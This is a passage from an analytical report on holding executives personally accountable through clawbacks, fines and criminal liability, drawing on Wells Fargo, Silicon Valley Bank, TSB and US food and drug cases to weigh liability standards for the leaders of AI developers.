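To ban a banker, the OCC has to show it is more likely than not that misconduct occurred, that it caused harm or brought the banker some gain, and that the banker was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Fines are easier to justify because the lowest tier requires no particular state of mind, and only the highest applies to people who acted knowingly. Both executives settled, so the OCC never had to prove its case against either at a full hearing.

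Tolstedt also pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation and a $100,000 fine. The charge concerned the May 2015 report to the risk committee, which omitted the dismissal figures and which she knew the OCC was likely to see. At trial, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had acted corruptly. The plea established that she had concealed information from the regulator, but not that she knew about any particular false account.

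The board needed much less proof. For the unvested awards, its pay committee only had to decide that a trigger had occurred. For the options, the board had to find cause for dismissal, which it did without holding a hearing or interviewing Tolstedt. It took about $66 million from her, six years before she pleaded guilty. If the board had waited for that kind of proof, the bank would have paid out her unvested awards long before the plea, and she could have cashed in the options.

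This speed made the process less fair, because the directors were judging a dispute in which they had an interest. The more Tolstedt had misled them, the less they were to blame for missing the problem. Two of the four who led the investigation, Stephen Sanger and Donald James, also served in 2016 on the committee that set her pay. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) argued that the report largely ignored the board's central role in the scandal.

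### Did the board act only because of public anger?

The board's earlier decisions support its critics. The share awards had included the broader forfeiture terms since 2013, yet the pay committee repeatedly chose not to use them:

- In February 2014, two months after the *Los Angeles Times* article, managers advised that the sales problems did not justify cutting pay for 2013.
- In February 2015 they gave the same advice about 2014. Loughlin considered it a "close call".
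- In February 2016 Stumpf argued that the committee should treat all his senior executives alike, including Tolstedt. Several directors objected, but the committee accepted his recommendation.
- In March 2016 the committee found no reason to reduce the 2013 award and paid it at 150% of target. This was the award from which the board clawed back $28 million from Stumpf a year later.

The board cancelled $60 million in awards only 17 days after the settlement made the scandal national news. Its best defence is that managers had hidden the true number of dismissals. But by February 2016 the chair of the risk committee already believed Tolstedt was deliberately misleading the board, and directors could have insisted on the figures they had requested nine months earlier. The directors admitted they should have demanded more detailed plans from managers and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

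Still, public anger alone had not been enough in the past. No chief executive had to give back a bonus after earlier scandals at large banks, according to Fortune (2016). The Wells Fargo board went further than its clawback policy required, according to *The Wells Fargo Clawback* (2016), a commentary for company lawyers. The mechanical clawback that Stark recommends might have recovered nothing here, because the figures it depends on were almost unaffected.

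The discretionary terms made the recovery possible, but the board seems to have needed outside pressure to use them. This is a weakness for an AI developer, because a near miss might never become public and create that pressure. One remedy would be to require the pay committee to make a decision after every serious incident and publish its reasons, while leaving the amount to its judgement. If Wells Fargo's committee had known about the 1,000 dismissals a year, it would then have had to explain publicly why they did not justify a pay cut.

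## Silicon Valley Bank and TSB: banking rules that attach responsibility to a post

Some banking rules attach responsibility to the post a person held, whereas Wells Fargo's directors had to work out afterwards how much blame each colleague deserved. A US rule presumes that the most senior people at certain failed financial companies are responsible for the failure unless they show they took proper care. British banks have to record who is in charge of each part of the business. If one part breaks the rules, a regulator can ask whether the person in charge took reasonable steps to prevent it.

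### The US presumption against top executives

Section 210(s) of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, recover pay from the leaders of a failed financial company. The FDIC can seek all the pay they received in the two years before it took control, with no time limit in cases of fraud. Under the act, pay includes salary and profits from selling the company's securities, so section 210(s) covers much more than Rule 10D-1.

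The FDIC can recover pay only from someone who was "substantially responsible" for the failure. Its 2011 rule, set out in eCFR's *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors*, defines this in two parts:

1. The executive did not use the skill and care that an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position would have used.
2. As a result, she caused a loss, alone or with others, that materially contributed to the company's failure.

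For most executives and directors, the FDIC has to prove both parts. But the rule presumes that the chair, chief executive, president and chief financial officer were substantially responsible, along with anyone in a similar role who made strategic, policy or company-wide operating decisions. They can rebut the presumption with evidence that they acted with ordinary care.

The rule also presumes someone responsible if a court has found them disloyal to the company, or if the authorities removed them when taking it over. They can rebut the presumption by showing that they did not cause a loss that contributed to the failure. The rule's text doesn't include that defence for a chief executive presumed responsible only because of her post.

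The presumption doesn't apply to people who joined in the last two years to help rescue the company, although the FDIC can still try to prove a case against them. Without this exception, few sensible people would take a job at a struggling company. An AI developer that hired a new head of safety after a near miss would need a similar exception.

If a rule like this covered AI developers, the chief executive in the opening case would have to prove that she had taken ordinary care. But the two-year period ends at the failure, not at the decision that caused it. If the failure happened in mid-2029, she would keep the $2 million bonus she received in early 2027, even if she had been careless.

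Putting the burden of proof on top executives is practical because they know what they asked and decided, while an outsider has to reconstruct it. But the FDIC controls a failed company's files, so a former executive may have to prove her care with documents that the FDIC holds. The penalty also may not match her degree of responsibility. The act tells the FDIC to make people "bear losses consistent with their responsibility", as Hinshaw's *FDIC Rules Designed to Claw Back Executive Compensation in Receivership Situations* notes, but the rule allows the FDIC to seek two full years of pay from anyone who was substantially responsible.

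### Why the presumption did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed on March 10, 2023, in the third-largest bank failure in US history. Its deposits had grown from about $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021, and more than 90% of them were uninsured. The bank had put close to $100 billion into long-term securities that paid only about 1.5%. When interest rates rose, those securities lost much of their value, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

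Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, would have been an obvious target for section 210(s). According to *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026), he acknowledged in court that he received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million in stock while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management.

But section 210(s) covers only companies that the government winds up under the "orderly liquidation authority", a Dodd-Frank Act procedure for financial companies whose collapse could endanger the whole system. The FDIC handled SVB under its older procedure for insured banks, so it had no special power to take back pay. A bill that senators introduced that month would have extended the power to any bank in FDIC receivership, according to the law firm Hirschler.

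A second bill, the RECOUP Act, got further. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 to send it to the full Senate (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Bipartisan Bill Allowing Failed Bank Executives' Pay to be Clawed Back*). The full Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In March 2026 senators reintroduced the first bill with a look-back period shorter than the original five years.

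| | Section 210(s) | RECOUP Act | Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | Those under the orderly liquidation authority | Banks with more than $10 billion in assets | Banks with $10 billion or more in assets |
| Look-back period | Two years | Two years | Three years |
| FDIC's choice | May recover pay | May recover pay | Must recover all or part of it |
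| Status | In force | Lapsed | In committee |

The RECOUP Act's clawback would have covered bonuses, equity pay, severance pay and profits from trading the bank's securities, according to the text in Davis Polk (2023). It would have applied to any senior executive "responsible for the failed condition" of the bank, and that wording became the main point of dispute. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, and the banking historian Charles Goodhart supported the clawback in a newspaper article. Davis Polk's *Strict liability for bank leadership* (2024) replied that it was unnecessary, unwise and without historical precedent.

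Whether the bill created strict liability depends on what "responsible" means. If it means "in charge", a chief executive would have to return her pay whenever her bank failed. If it means "to blame", the FDIC would have to show some fault, and the bill would be closer to section 210(s) without the presumption. Anyone who uses the word in a safety clawback for AI executives should define it.

By June 2026 the Senate had not acted on the newer bill since referring it to committee on March 11, according to Congress Docket's *Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act* (2026). A House bill from the same week, also still in committee, avoids the ambiguity because it would let regulators claw back pay from executives whose negligence caused a financial loss.

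### The lawsuits against SVB's former leaders

Without a clawback, the FDIC had to sue for damages. In January 2025 it accused 17 former SVB executives and directors of gross negligence, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC sues former SVB execs over bank closure* (2025). Judge Noël Wise let the case proceed that October, and it was still pending at the end of August 2026. The FDIC wants billions of dollars, far more than the defendants earned, but it has to prove fault and loss without a presumption in its favor.

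A related case has already produced a ruling on the conduct of SVB's officers. When SVB failed, the FDIC blocked about $2 billion that the bank's parent company had on deposit there. A trust representing the parent's creditors claimed the money, and in May 2025 the two sides agreed to fix the claim at $1.71 billion, subject to the FDIC's defences. The FDIC replied that the parent had helped the officers mismanage the bank. In February 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that she could judge the officers by ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than gross negligence (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026)).

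After a three-week trial, Freeman ruled for the FDIC on August 28. According to Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*, she found that the officers knew they were breaking the bank's limits on how much value it could lose if interest rates changed, and kept buying long-term securities anyway. The officers argued that they had doubted the model behind the limits, but Freeman called this a pretext. She also rejected their argument that they had relied on outside advisers, because they had repeatedly gone against the advice.

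Freeman wrote that the officers "either ignored or were unaware of these risks". She did not have to decide which, because the standard was negligence. The distinction could have decided the case under a knowledge-based standard, since the officers plainly knew about the broken limits but might have claimed not to understand how dangerous that was. The FDIC lost on one point, the unclean hands defence, partly because it had not proved wilful wrongdoing by clear and convincing evidence.

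Pay was part of the problem. Daniel Beck, the chief financial officer, received his largest ever cash bonus, about $1.4 million, in 2021. Freeman found that Beck was "encouraged" because nobody had reduced his pay for poor risk management. Beck and Becker lost no pay under the ruling. The parent company's creditors bore the loss, and whether the executives are liable depends on the FDIC's other suit.

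### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what that person is in charge of. Banks cannot leave important areas out. As the Bank of England explains, they must assign a list of "prescribed responsibilities" to particular people, including responsibility for following the rules on outsourcing.

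Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, the second of which requires them to take reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the business complies with regulation. A separate provision, the duty of responsibility, makes a senior manager answerable when the bank breaks a rule. The regulator has to show that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the area where the breach happened, and that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to take.

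Parliament originally wanted managers to carry the burden of proof. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that executives had chosen not to look because they knew they would not be punished for what they could not see. A law passed that year presumed a senior manager guilty of misconduct if her area broke the rules, unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps.

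The government dropped this presumption in 2016. It had decided to extend the regime to tens of thousands of other financial firms, many of them small, and thought reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. Banks had also objected that the presumption was unfair. Andrew Bailey, who then ran bank supervision at the Bank of England, said the change affected process rather than substance.

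Bailey's view is plausible when records are good, because a regulator can read the emails and minutes and judge what the manager did. When records are poor, the burden of proof matters a lot. A manager who asked few questions and wrote little down would probably lose under the 2013 law and might win under the present one. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring managers to keep records, because failing to keep them is then itself a breach.

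### British malus and clawback rules

The regime tells a bank who was in charge when something went wrong. Separate pay rules tell it when it must be able to cut that person's pay. Banks can add triggers to the minimum list:

| | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour or a material error by the employee | Yes | Yes |
| Material failure of risk management | Yes | Yes |
| Material fall in the financial performance of the bank or unit | Yes | No |
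| Minimum period for senior managers | Four years | Seven years, or ten if an investigation is under way |

A bank can therefore withhold unpaid bonuses after bad results even if nobody made a mistake. It can take back money it has already paid only if there was an error, misbehaviour or a failure of risk management. A technical failure at a bank would often count as a failure of risk management.

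In October 2025 the Bank of England cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers from seven years to four, and 2026 is the first full year under the new rules. The shorter period makes malus much weaker against problems that take years to appear. Suppose a senior manager receives £5 million in variable pay, and the bank discovers a serious failure three and a half years later. Under the old rules the bank had to defer at least £3 million and could pay none of it until the third year, so it would still have £2.4 million to withhold. Under the new rules it must defer at least £2.87 million but can pay that in four yearly instalments, so it might have only about £720,000 left to withhold.

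The clawback period did not change, so the bank could still try to recover the rest from the manager.

### TSB's failed migration

TSB is a British retail bank that had about 5.2 million customers in 2018. It used computer systems belonging to Lloyds, its former owner. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run it. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts.

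TSB moved most of its systems over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

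In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. Abarca was in charge of TSB's technology, the migration and the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had previously run. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its services unstable. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) contains no finding that he broke the rules deliberately or recklessly, or that he was dishonest.

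Abarca did not know that the platform would fail, but he had several warnings:

- In October 2017 a report that he had helped to write found problems in services TSB had already moved. Testing had missed some of the defects, and recovery had been too slow. That month's risk report to the board also warned that TSB still did not understand the risks from SABIS and its suppliers.
- In February 2018 SABIS had still not finished its system for managing suppliers.
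- On April 5 SABIS told Abarca in a letter that it was comfortable the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and only three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed that they were prepared.
- On April 10 the fourth supplier replied. The board met the same day to decide whether to give up its alternative plan, a copy of the Lloyds system.
- On April 17 Abarca told the board in writing that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied upon. TSB decided the next day to go ahead.

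The final step was close to irreversible. Once TSB had moved, it had almost no way to return to the Lloyds system.

### What Abarca should have asked

The PRA's criticisms of Abarca amount to four questions that he should have pursued with SABIS:

1. Had SABIS examined its suppliers' assurances critically, or just passed them on?
2. Which preparations had the suppliers completed, and which did they only expect to complete?
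3. Once the remaining tests were over, would SABIS and the suppliers confirm again that they were ready?
4. After so many problems with the services already moved, could SABIS cope with the rest?

Abarca relied on the letter of April 5, but much of it described what SABIS expected to happen. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations were subject to unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca knew that work remained, yet he did not ask for an updated letter before vouching for SABIS to the board.

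The PRA rejected two other reasons for trusting SABIS. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, but the outsourcing rules apply equally to group companies and outside suppliers. TSB's contracts required suppliers to meet the PRA's standards, but a bank must also check what its suppliers actually do.

Abarca's assurance mattered so much because the directors had little other information. The memo recommending the migration was 972 pages long but covered SABIS's readiness in a single paragraph of Abarca's statement. The board papers did not include the letter, so the directors could not see its caveats. An AI company's board would be in the same position if its head of safety reported that an outside tester had approved a new system but did not mention that the tester had not finished.

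In Abarca's defence, he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB meant to move only when they were ready. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the project. The immediate causes of the disruption were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and code, and a second letter from SABIS might have been as confident as the first. The PRA said that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it is hard to know whether better questions from him would have prevented it.

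This uncertainty is less of a problem for a role-based standard than it may seem. The test under the conduct rule is whether a manager took reasonable steps, and the PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. A knowledge-based clawback would probably have let him keep everything, since there was no finding that he had knowingly or recklessly broken the rules. A strict clawback would have cost him money even if he had asked all four questions.

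The fine was small. The PRA took 15% of his income for the last tax year before the migration and then gave him a 30% discount for settling:

£777,356.86 × 0.15 ≈ £116,600

£116,600 × 0.70 = £81,620

The fine was about a tenth of his annual income. A power to recover two years' pay, like the one in section 210(s), could have cost him around £1.5 million. The PRA found no evidence that he had gained financially from the breach, so the fine was purely a punishment. Because he settled, no tribunal reviewed the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

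The PRA fined Abarca for his own failure to ask questions. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the case leaves open whether a senior manager might also be liable for misconduct by subordinates. That would matter at an AI company if a test engineer hid a bad result from a head of safety who had asked the right questions.

### An experiment on bonuses and risk

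It is hard to tell from real banks whether the threat of losing a bonus makes people more careful, because banks differ in many other ways. Three Bank of England researchers and a colleague at the London School of Economics therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 173 people. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices*, compared three kinds of bonus, which they assigned at random:

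- A proportional bonus rose with the profit on the participant's investment. Losses cost the participant nothing.
- A capped bonus worked in the same way up to a maximum.
- A bonus with malus was proportional too, but the participant lost it if the investment failed in the following period.

Participants first chose how to invest an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then acted as investment managers at a bank and chose one of six assets with different risks and returns.

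Malus penalises risky choices more than safe ones. If an asset has a 5% chance of failing in each period, malus lowers the chance of keeping the bonus from 95% to about 90%, because the asset must survive two periods instead of one. With a 15% chance of failure, the chance of keeping the bonus falls from 85% to about 72%.

People with a proportional bonus took more risk at the bank than with their own inheritance. They were also more likely to choose high-risk assets than people with a cap or malus. But when the researchers paid a bonus only to people who reached a high profit target, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. A safe investment that misses the target earns no bonus, so the participant has little to lose by taking more risk.

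The researchers also measured effort. Participants could reveal more assets to choose from by doing tedious sums, and Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, report how many they attempted:

| Bonus | Average number of sums attempted | Share who attempted none |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 11.5 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 19.3% |
| With malus | 10.3 | 6.8% |

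Malus did not significantly reduce effort, while the cap may have. However, each group had fewer than 60 people, so the gap between 8.8% and 19.3% is about six people.

In a follow-up experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people took more risk when their bonus depended on beating their peers, and that caps and malus then did much less to restrain them. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. This suggests that an AI developer that rewards executives for beating rivals to a release could undo much of the benefit of a malus clause. A bonus condition that applies to the whole leadership team might be more effective.

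The experiments are limited evidence about how executives behave. Participants in the first one earned about £19 on average, and the delay before malus applied was imaginary. The researchers tested only malus, so the results don't show how people behave when they might have to return money they have already spent. Participants also knew the odds of failure for every asset, whereas Abarca and the chief executive in the opening case would have had to go looking for the danger. A closer test would let participants pay to find out whether an asset had a hidden flaw, and measure whether malus made them more willing to do so.

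## Food and drug executives convicted without proof that they knew

British regulators fined Carlos Abarca because he asked too few questions. US food and drug law can go further by holding an executive criminally liable for a violation she did not know about, if she had the authority to prevent it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine after its best-known case. The doctrine concerns crime rather than pay, but three drug executives gave up $34.5 million under it in 2007. Prosecutors had not accused them of knowing about the wrongdoing.

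The doctrine comes from cases about the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The act prohibits shipping food and drugs that are adulterated, for example by filth, or misbranded, for example by false labelling. A first violation is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove any particular state of mind. Violations committed with intent to defraud or mislead are felonies that carry up to three years.

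### Dotterweich and the "responsible share"

Dotterweich was president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repacked them under its own label. After it shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, a jury convicted him on three counts but could not agree whether the company was guilty. An appeals court threw out his conviction because it thought the act applied only to the company.

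The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, Justice Frankfurter (1943) reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with "a responsible share" in an illegal shipment commits the offence. He admitted that this could be hard on people who had no idea they were doing wrong, but said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who could at least have informed themselves rather than on a public that could not protect itself. He refused to define who has a responsible share and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

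Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal and that there was no evidence Dotterweich knew of the shipments. But he accepted that it might be proper to hold an executive responsible to the company and its shareholders for negligence and mismanagement. His objection would therefore largely not apply to a clawback for negligence, which returns money to the company.

### Rodents in a supermarket warehouse

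John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found extensive signs of rats and mice in the Baltimore warehouse, and in January 1972 the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his vice-president for legal affairs, who said the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but they still found contaminated food.

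Acme pleaded guilty to five counts. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each count. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had done anything wrong, but in 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that prosecutors have to show two things about an executive:

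1. Because of his position in the company, he had the responsibility and authority either to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
2. He failed to do so.

The executive can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Burger wrote that the act requires the highest standard of foresight and vigilance, but not what is objectively impossible. Even if Park could not fully control day-to-day conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

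The 1970 letter weakened Park's defence that he was entitled to rely on his staff. Nearly the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities, so after Philadelphia he had reason to doubt them. The court allowed prosecutors to use the letter to rebut this defence, but it did not make such a warning a requirement for conviction.

### Between a role-based and a strict standard

The Park test is like a role-based standard in that it depends on what an executive's post allowed her to control. But she may not be able to escape by showing that she took reasonable steps:

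| Can the executive escape by showing that... | British duty of responsibility | Park test | Strict clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| she did not know? | Not on that ground alone | No | No |
| she did what a competent person in her post would have done? | Yes | Unclear | No |
| she was powerless to prevent it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is unclear because Burger's opinion supports both answers. He described a duty to take measures that will ensure violations do not occur, which sounds close to strict liability. He also quoted an earlier opinion that preventing a violation usually takes no more care than society might reasonably expect. Justice Potter Stewart called this "the language of negligence" and agreed with it, but he dissented because the trial judge had not explained the standard to the jury and had in effect told them to convict Park if they thought he was guilty. In 1948 the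 Senate had voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the change.

The answer would have mattered to Abarca if he had asked SABIS all the right questions and TSB's migration had still failed. In Britain, he would have had a good defence that he had taken reasonable steps. Under the stricter reading of Park, he would have had to argue that he was powerless to prevent the failure, which is difficult for someone who could have refused to vouch for the supplier.

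The powerlessness defence would be even harder for the chief executive of an AI developer to establish, because she can usually delay a release. Grocers know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe. If the only sure way to prevent a failure is to release nothing, the defence gives her almost no protection and the Park test comes close to strict liability.

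### Prison for the owners of an egg company

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 an officially estimated 56,000 or so Americans fell ill from eggs contaminated with salmonella, and investigators traced the outbreak to the company. They found rodents in the buildings and manure piled to the rafters. Quality Egg's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

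Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated, and the government conceded that it had found nobody at the company who did. But barns and hens had been testing positive for salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often. The company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010, when a federal rule began to require egg tests after such results. That test followed an outbreak at a restaurant the company supplied, and it was negative. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but did not apply the same methods effectively in Iowa.

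The trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison. They appealed, arguing that the constitutional right to due process forbids imprisoning people who neither did anything wrong themselves nor knew of the violation.

In July 2016 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences two to one. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, Judge Murphy (2016) answered that the DeCosters were liable for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees had done. The judge added that the government did not have to prove knowledge, because the act protects public health, the penalty was relatively small, and a misdemeanour conviction would not gravely damage their reputations.

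Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read Park as requiring negligence because he thought that imprisoning executives purely for what subordinates did would raise serious due process concerns. Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He saw no evidence of a guilty mind and perhaps none of negligence, and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. Three other judges later voted for the full court to rehear the case but were outvoted, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017.

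Because both judges in the majority found negligence, the case does not settle whether a court could imprison an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution. The DeCosters are also a poor example of innocent ignorance, because they had years of evidence that their hens might be infected, although they did not know that particular eggs were. An AI chief executive would be in a similar position if early versions of a system kept failing a safety test and she released the final version without repeating the test. She would keep her pay under a clawback that required knowledge of the particular flaw, but she would probably be held responsible under the Park test.

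The due process argument is weaker against clawbacks because they take money rather than liberty. Due process also restricts only the government, so it would not stop a company from enforcing a clawback clause in an employment contract.

### The $34.5 million from Purdue's executives

Purdue Frederick, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead. Between 1995 and 2001, some of its supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue told some health care providers that the active ingredient was harder for abusers to extract for injection, although in the company's own study, crushing a tablet and stirring it in water had released about 68% of the ingredient.

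Three executives pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour solely as responsible corporate officers. They did not admit knowing about the false marketing, but let the court accept the facts in support of their pleas. Michael Friedman, the former chief executive, agreed to pay $19 million; Howard Udell, the chief legal officer, $8 million; and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientific officer, $7.5 million. They also received probation, community service and fines of $5,000 each, according to Policy & Medicine's *Friedman vs. Sebelius* (2012).

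The law firm Duane Morris describes the large payments as disgorgement of money the executives had made at Purdue. On that description, the executives had to give up pay without proof that they knew of the wrongdoing. Unlike in an ordinary clawback, the money went to a Virginia fund connected with policing fraud against Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, rather than back to Purdue. This was sensible because Purdue had just admitted to a felony and had little claim to a refund. A safety clawback could also send the money elsewhere when the AI company itself was at fault.

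The executives also agreed to the amounts as part of a plea bargain, in return for the government agreeing that they would not go to prison. The maximum fine was $100,000 each, so together they paid 115 times what the court could have fined them. The size of the payments may reflect how much the executives wanted to avoid prison, as well as what they had earned from the false marketing. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge James Jones approved the totals without explaining how the two sides had calculated them.

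Jones found it a close question whether to send the executives to prison. He noted that they had chosen to accept responsibility for the business and were "generously rewarded" for it, but he decided that prison was not appropriate without proof that they knew of the wrongdoing. He was willing to let them lose millions of dollars without that proof. This distinction is useful for AI companies because it treats high pay as partly a reward for taking responsibility for problems that an executive may not see.

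Because of the convictions, the US health department also barred all three men from doing business with federal health programmes, which can end a career in the drug industry. It first sought a 20-year exclusion, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, and later settled on 12. In July 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the department could exclude them for the misdemeanours, but that its choice of 12 years was arbitrary. Fleder (2012), in *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*, reports that the judges sent the case back but did not fully agree.

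Goldenheim's lawyers had argued in the *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim* that the conviction itself would punish him harshly and permanently. The exclusion suggests that they were right, and that the Eighth Circuit was later too optimistic about the effects of a misdemeanour conviction. A clawback without a criminal conviction would avoid some of this damage, though other employers might still treat it as a sign of guilt.

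### How prosecutors use the doctrine

Lawyers disagree about how common these prosecutions are, and there seems to be no reliable count. Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* calls them relatively rare. Hogan Lovells' *White House Issues Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement of Regulatory Offenses* says prosecutors have brought them regularly over the past decade, though the number has risen and fallen.

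The FDA has published nonbinding criteria for recommending a prosecution. According to Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine*, the agency considers the person's position, her relationship to the violation and her authority to correct it, and may also consider whether she ignored earlier warnings. Park and the DeCosters had all received warnings. Prosecutors may therefore spare many of the blameless executives whom the doctrine could reach, but those executives depend on prosecutors' restraint.

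An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 discourages prosecuting people who did not know they were breaking a regulation, describing strict-liability regulatory crimes as "generally disfavored". Prosecutors are to prioritize people who knowingly break rules and cause significant harm, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The order does not change the law, as Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) points out, so a later administration could bring more Park cases without new legislation.

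The Justice Department has also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which used to supervise food and drug prosecutions. Ropes & Gray expects more civil cases as a result of these changes (*FDA Enforcement Review*, 2026). In March 2026, the department issued its first corporate enforcement policy to cover all its criminal cases. The policy is meant to persuade companies to report their own offences, according to Hull and Walsh's *What Does DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy Mean* (2026).

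Prosecutors did convict senior executives in 2025, but for deliberate conduct. That March, three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty over a scheme to conceal a fault that made the company's lead tests give falsely low results. The former chief executive admitted intent to defraud and mislead, and received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine. The DeCosters had gone to prison and paid $100,000 each without any finding that they knew their eggs were contaminated. The scale of the harm may explain part of the difference, but the two cases show that proof of knowledge does not always bring a heavier penalty.

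The executive order leaves room for clawbacks, because it opposes criminal punishment without proof of intent and encourages agencies to use civil remedies instead.

### Would a supplement maker's rule work for AI?

In October 2026 Giorgos Tsetis, a co-founder of the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, called for AI leaders to face personal legal liability, as leaders in his own industry do. US law treats supplements as a kind of food, so the Park doctrine applies to the people who run supplement companies. Tsetis argues that the risk of personal liability helped Nutrafol earn customers' trust and made him worry about dangers that no safety checklist covered.

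His proposal for AI is more lenient. He would hold leaders liable if they released systems they knew posed serious risks, underfunded their safety teams, ignored the teams' warnings, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He does not want to punish every failure, because nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe.

That is a fair reason not to copy the Park doctrine, but it weakens the argument he draws from his own experience. Tsetis looked for unlisted dangers while working under a law that could punish him for missing them. An AI executive who never looked would have no warnings to ignore and nothing to hide. Only the underfunding test might apply to her, and it measures negligence rather than knowledge.

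His first ground also has a problem common to knowledge tests. It would cover almost every AI leader if general awareness of risk were enough, but it would miss executives like the DeCosters if it required knowledge of a specific flaw.

Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, and a knowledge requirement would be easier on their leaders than the law he worked under at Nutrafol. But any personal liability might make those leaders delay profitable releases, so his proposal may not serve his investments.

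He leaves open whether liability should be civil or criminal, while some legislators have proposed bills that would jail AI executives. That choice should affect how much the law requires an executive to have known. A legislature could follow Jones's distinction in the Purdue case by requiring proof of knowledge to imprison an executive, but not to recover her pay if she had the authority to prevent a failure and did not use it.

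## Boeing's 737 MAX: when directors must have known, or chosen not to

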